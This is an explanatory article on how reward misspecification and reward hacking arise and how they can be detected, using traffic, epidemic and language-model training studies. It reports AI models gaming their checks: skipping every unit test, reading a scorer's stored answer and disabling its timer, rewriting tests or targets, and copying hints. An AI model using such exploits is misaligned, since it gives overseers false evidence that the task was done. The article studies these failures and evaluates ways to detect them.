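# Detecting misspecified rewards from policy behaviour, trusted reference policies and reasoning traces

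## What is a misspecified reward, and what evidence of it can a detector see?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a program scores what happened, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score, which people design, is called the reward. A reward is misspecified if it differs from what its designers want, and an agent can then score highly while doing something they never intended. Designers would like to notice this before they deploy the agent, but they often settled for the flawed reward because they had no good way to measure the real goal. They therefore cannot simply check the agent against that goal, so detection methods use indirect evidence.

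In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a highway where cars from an on-ramp have to merge into traffic on the main road. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and braking when they come too close to the car ahead. A neural network sets the acceleration of the rest, using the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly in front and behind. The designers want short commutes, but they reward the network for the average speed of the cars, which seems like a similar goal.

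With a small network, the controlled car merges, and the cars on the main road slow down slightly to let it in. With a larger network, the car stops on the ramp and stays there. Average speed goes up because the cars on the main road, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer have to brake. But the average commute gets longer because the passengers in the stopped car remain stuck.

The network's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into an acceleration. For a language model, the policy is the rule it uses to produce text. The proxy reward, r̃, is the score that training maximises, which here is average speed. The true reward, r*, is the score that would capture what the designers want, which here is commute time with some weight on gentle acceleration. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give a precise test: a proxy is misspecified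 if it does not preserve the order in which the true reward ranks outcomes. In the merge case, r̃(stop) > r̃(merge), while r*(stop) < r*(merge).

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true reward, as the stopped car does. Definitions differ in where they set the threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking only if its true reward falls below that of a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving. A misspecified reward does not always lead to hacking. Pan and colleagues tested nine misspecified rewards, and with five of them the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. But *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, except in trivial cases, no proxy is unhackable when every possible policy is allowed.

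### Three ways for a reward to go wrong

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three kinds. The first is misweighting, where the proxy has the same terms as the true reward but gives them the wrong weights. Suppose the true reward combines commute time with a penalty on acceleration, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. A proxy with too small a penalty will produce quick commutes but too much carbon.

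An ontological misspecification uses a different quantity to represent the same concept. For example, "congestion" could mean a long average commute or a low average speed, and a designer might reasonably pick either. The merge case is an ontological misspecification because these two measures usually agree but disagree about the stopped car.

In a scope misspecification, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city might monitor speed only on highways because monitoring every road is too expensive. A traffic controller could then improve its score by pushing congestion onto local streets.

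Some kinds of reward error are easier to check for than others. If a reward is misweighted, the training log already contains every relevant quantity, so an engineer who doubts the weights can recompute the total with different ones. The city with sensors only on its highways cannot add local streets to its total, because it has no data on them.

### Rewards that a program can check

Much of the recent progress in language models comes from training on verifiable rewards, which are computed by an automatic check called a verifier, for example by matching the response against a known answer. The verifier usually returns 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines a hack in this setting as an incorrect response that the verifier accepts.

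In programming, the check is typically a set of unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls passing them a proxy for working code. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a serious failure of this proxy. A model given a partly written code repository and told to make all the unit tests pass added a short function that made the testing software skip every test. In the test environment of *EvilGenie* (2025), an agent can pass the tests by writing the expected answers directly into its solution, having the solution read them from the test case file, or editing the testing script. The environment holds back up to ten test cases that the agent does not know about, to catch solutions made only of memorised answers.

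The evaluation organisation METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the program o3 submitted searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure the real running time. A model receives no reward during an evaluation, so METR treats such cases as evidence of what the model learned to do for reward in training.

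How evaluators count these runs can greatly change the result. METR (2026) estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

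Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. In the case of the skipped tests, the trace contained the plan in plain English: to skip all tests, define a function that always skips. A person or another model can learn things from such a trace that would take close study to find in the finished code. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the trace as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. A traffic controller has no such trace, so a detector for it has to rely on what the cars do.

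### Evidence without the true reward

If the true reward were available for every action, a detector could compare it directly with the specified reward. Pan and colleagues point out that in applications such as traffic control or epidemic response, the true reward may be available only occasionally, or never. Language models have the same problem. Outside mathematics and code, the verifier is often a list of criteria or another model acting as judge, and nobody has measured how accurate its verdicts are.

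*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting where both the proxy reward and the true score can be measured. A language model had to cite the features of a request that explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked it. The rules cover only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out exactly which features were relevant. The researchers trained the model on a weaker proxy reward, which checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three settled the decision. The proxy reward finished at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Without the exact calculation, an engineer would have seen only the high proxy reward and no sign of the decline.

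A detector can use a trusted policy as a substitute for the true reward. A trusted policy is a reference policy that people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. In the traffic experiments, it was a small or medium-sized network. The detector compares what the trusted policy and the new policy would do in the situations the new policy encounters. On the ramp, for example, the trusted policy would accelerate into a gap where the new one brakes to a halt. A large difference raises an alarm about the new policy as a whole. This method can raise false alarms, because a policy that is better than the trusted one will also differ from it.

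Other evidence comes from changes across networks of different sizes or across checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a model that trained on medical and science questions with a weak language model as its grader. The grader's scores rose sharply, while scores from a stronger panel of graders rose much less and levelled off. With a better grader in training, the two sets of scores stayed close together. Such a comparison can flag the checkpoint after which higher reward no longer seems to bring higher quality, but it requires a second grader that is better than the one used in training.

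A detector can also examine one response at a time. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave language models a task and another model's response, including any tool use, and asked for the probability that the response was a hack. A detector can also use the model's written reasoning as evidence, as well as the numerical activity inside the network as it produces the text. Wang and colleagues list several detectors that read this activity, which requires access to the network itself.

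Sometimes the proxy reward itself is evidence of a hack. On tasks with open-ended scores, METR looked for runs with suspiciously high scores and inspected them by hand. This doesn't work on pass/fail tasks, because a hack and a legitimate solution both score 1.

These detectors flag a policy, a checkpoint or a response, and somebody then has to infer what fault in the reward encouraged the behaviour. In OpenAI's training runs, a monitor that read the model's reasoning and actions showed two large spikes in hacking, each due to an exploit that worked in nearly all of the training environments. Staff noticed each spike and patched the underlying bug, and the hacking rate fell. METR describes a less clear case, in which a model wrongly assumed that it could reach stored answers to some programming problems and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might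 have instilled the habit, but there was no leak to fix. On another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden, and METR could not tell whether they had learned to break the rule for a higher score or had merely forgotten it.

### Scoring a detector

To test a detector, researchers need cases whose true status they already know. One of Pan and colleagues' traffic tasks has ten policies, few enough to work through by hand. One of the researchers used the true reward to label seven of them problematic and three acceptable. Without access to these labels, the detector gives each policy a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

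Suppose that the threshold produces six alarms and that five of them fall on problematic policies. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 5/6, or 83%. Recall, the share of problematic policies that the detector catches, is 5/7, or 71%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable policies that set off an alarm, here 1/3, or 33%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

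F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This comes to 0.77. The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by catching one obvious case and missing the rest.

A detector can, however, score well by flagging every policy. If it flags all ten, recall is 100%, precision is 70%, and F1 rises to 0.824, even though the false-positive rate is also 100%. Pan and colleagues report the same 0.824 as the best F1 for their detectors on this task, after trying every threshold. The score is that high because most of the policies were bad, so it is no evidence that the detectors could tell which ones were.

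AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random problematic case above a random acceptable one, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Chance is 50% and a perfect ranking is 100%. The best detectors on this task had an AUROC of 81.0%. With seven problematic and three acceptable policies, there are 21 pairs to rank, and 81.0% corresponds to ranking 17 of them correctly. With so few policies, a single pair changes the result by almost five percentage points.

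A detector that ranks responses well can still raise many false alarms. Quan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, which is close to the traffic figure. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 35.3% of the clean responses because its suspicion scores were high overall. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a Google model, reached an AUROC of 0.960 and flagged 2.2%. Raising the threshold for GPT-5 Nano would reduce its false alarms but miss more hacks. The acceptable balance depends on how rare hacking is and what happens after an alarm. METR said that both of its methods for finding suspicious o3 runs had a very high false-positive rate, but it still used them to pick out a small set of runs for people to read.

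## Why can a flawed reward look harmless until the agent becomes more capable?

A weak agent may never find the behaviour that a flawed reward favours. The small network on the highway ramp merged normally, so an engineer who tested only that network would have had no reason to doubt average speed as a reward. To find out how often this happens, Pan and colleagues trained agents of varying capability on their nine misspecified rewards and recorded the true reward, which the agents never received. The agents in these 2022 experiments were small networks controlling simulators, not language models.

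### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

The traffic simulator includes the highway ramp and a bottleneck where the road narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. In the COVID simulator, the agent sets social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day it sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and can tighten, loosen or keep the rules. In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river. In the glucose simulator, it chooses insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes.

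Pan and colleagues measured capability mainly by network size. They varied the width and number of layers, which changed the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. The table gives the results as the networks grew.

| Simulator | What the designers want | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
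| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Low economic, health and political costs | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
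| COVID | Same | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Low cost of treatment | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell sharply at a capability level where the agent's behaviour changed in kind. Pan and colleagues call such levels phase transitions. Only one of the four misweighted rewards did harm, compared with three of the four ontological ones, but nine rewards are too few to show that wrong weights are generally safer.

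A larger network does not always make a better agent, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other things. In Riverraid, they varied the length of training, using the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but the true reward fell as training continued, which had not happened when they increased the network's size.

The traffic simulator rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Smaller steps, which allow more precise driving, lowered the true reward and left the proxy about the same. In the COVID simulator, randomly testing more of the population gave the agent a clearer view of the outbreak. The true reward fell slightly, and the proxy again barely changed.

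### What the more capable agents did

In the COVID case with a phase transition, the proxy includes economic and health costs but leaves out political cost. The smaller network reacts only after infections have spread, and then has to impose strict rules. The larger network acts much sooner, so it keeps intensive-care use low and never needs rules as strict, which makes it better on both parts of the proxy. But it restricts people while hospitals show few signs of an outbreak, which raises the political cost.

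Many people would call the larger network's behaviour good public health policy. It counts as a failure because Pan and colleagues included political cost in the true reward. A designer who had not thought of political cost would have seen the agent as improving.

The glucose case also depends on whose goal is treated as the true one. The proxy is a medical measure of the risk that the patient's blood sugar becomes dangerously low. The true reward is based on the patient's expenses, combining the expected cost of hospital visits with the cost of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves the price of about 4,200 units. Even so, the larger network's treatment cost more overall. The true reward declined gradually as networks grew, with no sudden drop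 at a particular size.

A proxy reward can look safe in the trend across network sizes while individual agents hack it. In the game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, although shooting enemies is the main way to score. The true reward still rose with network size, because larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level, and got a high proxy reward for staying alive without shooting.

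### Why a positive correlation did not prevent hacking

A proxy reward can cause trouble even when it correlates strongly with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards across 30 runs of each of two checkpoints of a network, one from the first 1% of training and one with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower after training but usually still high. It was negative only for the highway merge with average speed as the proxy.

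These correlations are measured across runs of the same policy, so they can miss hacking, which is a change from one policy to another. Suppose simulated outbreaks vary in severity. Under any policy, milder outbreaks improve both the proxy and the true reward, so the two are positively correlated. Switching to early restrictions might add roughly the same political cost to every run. The correlation would remain, but the average true reward would fall.

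Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a case where a positive correlation would be enough. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score X plus independent random noise Z, and that both follow a normal distribution. The expected true score at a proxy score of x̂ is then:

E[X | x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a third of the variance of the true score, each extra point of proxy score comes with 0.75 extra points of true score on average. Optimisation then raises the true score by less than the proxy score, but never lowers it. However, Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall in their experiments, so they concluded that this kind of noise could not be the whole explanation. In the failures Pan and colleagues describe, the proxy rewards a behaviour that the true reward penalises, such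 as stopping on the ramp.

### Are the drops really abrupt?

Phase transitions are a problem for safety testing because tests on smaller agents don't reveal them in advance. However, Pan and colleagues' experiments provide limited evidence for exact thresholds. Their definition of a phase transition is qualitative and sets no minimum steepness. They also used few networks. One of the traffic tasks in their later detection benchmark, which reuses these policies, has only ten. If ten networks increased in size by a constant ratio over a hundredfold range, each would be about 1.7 times as large as the one before, or about 2.8 times over a ten-thousandfold range. A change that looks sudden on the plot could therefore be gradual over a near-tripling in size.

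Reinforcement learning is also partly random, so two networks of the same size can end up behaving differently. To show that size caused a change, an experimenter would need several training runs on each side of the threshold. Otherwise, they could mistake a single run that happened to find the exploit for a phase transition.

The choice of metric can also make gradual change look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* about emergent abilities, skills that small language models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly show. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of L tokens (words or parts of words) and gets each token right with probability p. If errors are independent, the whole answer is right with a probability of about p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p).

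Suppose an answer has five tokens (L = 5) and the chance of getting each one right, p, rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a skill that appears late. A small test makes the change look even more sudden, because a model with 3% accuracy will often score zero on 20 questions.

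Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Accuracy on long answers appeared to jump as the models grew, but counting token errors on the same outputs showed a smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. The family had only four sizes, and the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the tests could not show what happened between those two sizes. In a larger collection of tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They did not claim that real jumps are impossible.

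Later work has found jumps that remain under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that partly trained models began to improve on two multiple-choice tests once their pre-training loss, the error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. The same threshold appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length.

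Schaeffer and colleagues' method of counting jumps has also drawn objections. Their emergence score divides the full range of a model family's results by the typical step from one size to the next, and they looked for scores above 100. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, an obvious jump that has an emergence score of only 8.5. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that metrics explain some but not all of the reported jumps. It leaves open which jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

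The metric argument applies only weakly to the traffic results, because commute time and acceleration are continuous and the true reward adds them up without a pass mark. The behaviour also changed, from merging to stopping. But sparse sampling of network sizes is a problem here, as it was for the GPT-3 results. Between the sizes tested, the share of runs in which the network stops the car might grow with size, and the average commute would then lengthen gradually. Pan and colleagues' evidence is therefore stronger for a change in behaviour between small and large networks than for a sharp threshold at a particular size.

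### Smooth decline under a learned reward

Gao and colleagues found a decline with no jump. They studied language models that optimise the score of a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, which they call the gold score, as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels as proxies.

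They optimised each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This doesn't train the language model further, but a larger n still optimises more strongly for the proxy score.

To measure how far the optimised policy π had moved from the initial one, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response that π produces, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under π than under the initial policy, and then averages over responses:

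KL = E_π[log(π(response) / π_init(response))]

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. It comes to about 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at zero by definition. The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

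The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so they could predict the highest gold score that a given size would allow. A developer with curves like these could estimate when to stop optimising, but could not forecast a phase transition this way if the smaller agents showed no decline.

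However, these curves show what happens as one policy is optimised further against its proxy, not what happens as policies become more capable. Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Both reached their highest gold score at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Greater capability did not make the hacking worse in this comparison, but it covered only two model sizes.

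These results may differ from Pan and colleagues' because the rewards have different kinds of flaws. Rewarding average speed creates one large loophole, which an agent either uses or does not. A learned reward model probably has many small errors, and averaging over varied prompts would smooth out any sudden change on a single prompt. The gold score also comes from a reward model, so it would not reveal a hack that both models score highly.

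*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the work to methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A parabola in d fitted about as well, so the smooth rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. In these experiments, lower-capacity models relied more on simple features such as response length, so a smaller model may do worse than a larger one on that kind of flaw.

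### How quickly language models start to hack

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) describes hacking in programming environments from Anthropic's own production training. The researchers first gave a model information about possible hacks, through training documents or instructions, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those hacks worked. One hack ended the program with a success code before any test could fail. The model learned to hack, and at the same point in training its scores on evaluations of wider misbehaviour, such as sabotage, rose sharply.

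The researchers tracked these measures during training, so the sharp rise shows that the measures depend on training time, not that a more capable model would hack where a weaker one would not. The model also knew about the hacks beforehand, which probably made the hacking start earlier. A sudden onset is not surprising in reinforcement learning. While a hack is rare, it seldom earns a reward, so training does little to encourage it. But each success makes the next more likely, so hacking can quickly become common without any jump in ability.

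*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) compared several models in a setting where the true reward is easy to compute. The model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It writes its expression in one file, and a second file contains the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, while the true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass by changing the target or rewriting the test to always succeed.

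With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to hack, and the others got better at the real task. Size does not explain which models hacked. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 3 billion parameters, learned to change the target to a number it could reach, but the 7-billion-parameter model from the same series did not hack.

The researchers then added a common preparatory step to the training of models that had not hacked. They fine-tuned each one on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks. The models still almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began, but several were exploiting the proxy within 100 training steps. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had not hacked before, now rewrote the test, and its hacking rate in the final evaluation was 96.3%. When the researchers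 removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero.

An engineer who checked the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning would have found almost nothing wrong, but it later became the worst hacker in the experiment. Khalifa and colleagues smoothed their curves with a rolling average, which blurs jumps, so it is harder to tell how sudden the change was. The metric is unlikely to have created the rise, since the hacking rate is the share of attempts that involve hacking and does not require several steps to succeed at once.

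The evidence that hacking depends on capability is mixed. After the same fine-tuning, the hacking rate stayed below 20% for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, but reached 80 to 90% during training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. However, Llama-3.1-8B barely hacked at all. The models also differ in earlier training as well as size.

Khalifa and colleagues then tested whether some small models had resisted only because they had seen too few examples of hacks. They kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B now reached a hacking rate of about 80% in all three conditions, and got there sooner when the share of hacks was higher. So its earlier resistance did not mean it was too weak to exploit the reward.

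## Can the split between proxy and true reward be caught during training?

The proxy reward rises whether a model is learning the task or learning to hack the reward. To tell the two apart, an engineer needs information that the training reward does not supply, such as human judgments of sampled outputs. With that information, the engineer can detect a split between proxy and true reward after it has begun. Predicting a split is harder, and there is much less evidence that it can be done.

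### Why the proxy curve is not enough

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and also some incorrect ones. The acceptance rate p is the probability of a correct response, p_G, plus the probability of a hack, p_H:

p = p_G + p_H

Training raises p, the rate at which the policy earns the proxy reward, but the reward is the same whether or not the policy truly succeeds. If p goes from 70% to 90%, the true success rate might have risen by 20 percentage points or fallen by 25.

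*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a general version of this (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Suppose two training runs have the same verifier, starting model and random choices, but every accepted response is correct in one run and some are hacks in the other. The first step produces the same response, reward and update in both runs, so every later step is also identical. A monitor that uses only the training record must therefore raise an alarm in both runs or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

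The proof applies only to monitors that have no information about what makes a response correct. A person who reads a program and sees that it skips its tests has some of that information, so reading samples can reveal a split between proxy and true reward that studying reward curves or gradients cannot.

### Auditing a sample at each checkpoint

The most direct method is to draw random outputs at each checkpoint and have someone establish whether each one does the task. Suppose the proxy pass rate rises from 70% to 90% between two checkpoints. An auditor examines 50 outputs from each and finds that true success has fallen from about 65% to 40%. The standard error of a rate r measured on n samples is:

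SE = √(r(1 − r)/n)

This gives a standard error of 6.7 points for the first checkpoint and 6.9 for the second. The standard error of the 25-point drop is √(6.7² + 6.9²), or 9.7 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 44 points. The audit shows that true success fell, but it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the drop.

Estimating a single rate r to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 1.96 standard errors to be at most 10 points. This takes about 96 samples in the worst case, when r is 50%. A margin of 5 points takes about 385.

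An auditor can estimate true success more precisely with the same effort by examining only accepted outputs. The training log already gives the pass rate, and a rejected output cannot be a hack. If the verifier never rejects correct work, true success is the pass rate multiplied by the share of accepted outputs that are correct. In the example, that share falls from 93% to 44%. With 50 accepted outputs from each checkpoint, the standard error of the drop in true success is 6.8 points, compared with 9.7 when the same number are drawn from all outputs. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct work, the auditor has to sample rejected outputs too.

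Small audits often miss rare hacks. If 1% of outputs are hacks, a random sample of 50 will contain none 61% of the time, and a sample needs about 300 outputs to have a 95% chance of including one. Rare hacks can still matter a great deal. Several of Khalifa and colleagues' models were led to hack by fine-tuning data in which an audit of 50 solutions would have missed every hack 55% of the time.

Auditors also make mistakes, which can hide a decline. If the auditor in the example mistakes 30% of hacks for correct work, measured success falls only from 66.5% to 55%. That drop is only slightly larger than its standard error, so 50 samples would no longer show a clear decline. Frequent testing, on the other hand, makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Auditing a fresh sample before stopping the run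 would remove most of these false alarms.

The spacing of checkpoints matters because some hacks spread quickly. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with the answer in the prompt. When the prompt stated the answer directly, the model reached a nearly perfect reward within a few training steps. When the prompt disguised the answer as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12, the model took longer to do so. Audits at widely spaced checkpoints would find the direct version of the hack only after it had become the model's usual behaviour.

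### When hacks take over, and what audits can correct

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also derives the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q), and it changes over training time t as follows:

dp_G/dt = (1 − q) dp/dt − p dq/dt

The term (1 − q) dp/dt is the gain from accepting more responses. The term p dq/dt is the loss as accepted responses shift towards hacks. True success falls whenever the loss exceeds the gain. In the audit example, q rises from 7% to 56%, which outweighs the 20-point rise in acceptance.

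Whether q grows depends on how the model's parameters connect different kinds of response. Let s_G be the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of correct responses, and let s_H and s_N be the same for hacks and rejected responses. The hacked share grows exactly when:

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Leakage is the product (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N). It is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. The other term, hack bias, is never negative and grows with q, the share of rewarded examples that are hacks. Hacking can therefore reinforce itself, although strongly negative leakage can stop it.

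The researchers tested this on a simulated problem in which a policy chooses one response to each prompt. The verifier initially accepted two-thirds of the responses. When 10% of the accepted responses were hacks, reward and correctness rose together. At 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, it rose at first and then fell, so a few encouraging audits early in a run do not guarantee that correctness will keep rising. The outcome also depended on the features of the rejected responses. When the researchers changed only those features and kept the initial share of hacks at 30%, correctness fell early, fell later or kept rising.

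They also trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, giving a twelve-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. Over 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

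The researchers then repeated the training with audits that compared accepted responses with the full answer. They used the results to adjust each update, making the hacks they found less likely while trying not to slow the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2%, and it still reached 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of accepted responses, about 72 per run instead of 293. Training with a simpler correction, which made those hacks less likely without protecting acceptance, was slower but gave slightly better final results. The correctness labels seem to have mattered more than the exact form of the correction.

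The conditions favoured auditing because the labels were exact and 39% of the model's responses were hacks at the start, so even a small sample contained plenty of examples. If a hack appeared only once in a thousand responses, a small sample would contain few examples, if any, for the correction to use.

### Checks kept out of training

An automatic check not used in training can cover thousands of outputs, which makes sampling error negligible. The hidden test cases in *EvilGenie* are one example, and Wang and colleagues used two others. In one set of maths problems, each problem's ID number was secretly its answer. They replaced the ID with a wrong number and counted a response as a hack if the model then failed. In another set, the verifier accepted any negative number, so they rescored the responses with a verifier without this flaw.

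These checks worked because the researchers had planted the loopholes and knew what to change, whereas an engineer looking for an unknown loophole has to guess. A held-out check helps only when it scores a response differently from the training verifier. If both checked only the last two digits of the twelve-digit answer, their scores would rise together while the model copied the hint. Hidden tests written by a different author, or altered versions of the task, are less likely to share the verifier's flaw.

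A held-out check also becomes less useful if engineers use it to choose between checkpoints. Keeping the checkpoint with the highest score is a mild form of the best-of-n selection that Gao and colleagues studied, and it favours checkpoints that exploit errors in the check.

### Changing format and content separately

When the reward comes from a language model acting as judge, a developer can test whether the judge is responding to substance or to presentation. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, create two sets of variants of each response. Five format variants change the layout, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, while keeping the meaning and almost the same length. Five content variants keep the layout but paraphrase the text or extract its key information. The format sensitivity, Δ_format,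 is the original score minus the average score of the format variants. The content sensitivity, Δ_content, is the equivalent for the content variants. They combine into a gaming score:

G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The test flags a response if G exceeds a threshold, usually 0.6, which the researchers chose using separate labelled examples.

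One good summary scored 8.1 out of 10 from the judge and 7.9 from people. Its Δ_format was 0.08 and its Δ_content was 0.15, so G was 0.35 and the test did not flag it. A repetitive summary full of bullet points and headings scored 8.2 from the judge but only 5.1 from people. Its Δ_format was 0.31 and its Δ_content was −0.12, so G was about 1.6. G is only guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 when neither sensitivity is negative, although Akter and colleagues state that it always does. The content variants are also a questionable measure of substance. A good judge should give a faithful paraphrase nearly the same score as the original, which can leave the denominator close to zero and make G erratic.

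Akter and colleagues tested their detector on language models using 32 combinations of task, model size, training method and judge, with ten checkpoints in each. Three people labelled 1,200 pairs of responses, and at least two had to agree on each label. About 17% of the pairs were gaming. The headline figures are 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, but these match the results for just one task and judge (summarisation scored by GPT-4). Other tables give overall figures of 71.7% and 75.2%. At those overall rates, the detector would flag about 215 of the 1,200 pairs, 61 of them wrongly, and miss about 51 of the 205 gaming cases.

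These figures are for the stress test combined with two other detectors, one of which tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. Removing the stress test lowered F1 modestly, from 0.734 to 0.694. On its own, the stress test caught 76% of gaming that relied on format, but only 12 to 18% of cases involving confident falsehoods, flattery or invented citations. The correlation tracker caught 67 to 71% of those cases, but it needs human scores, so it is a form of audit.

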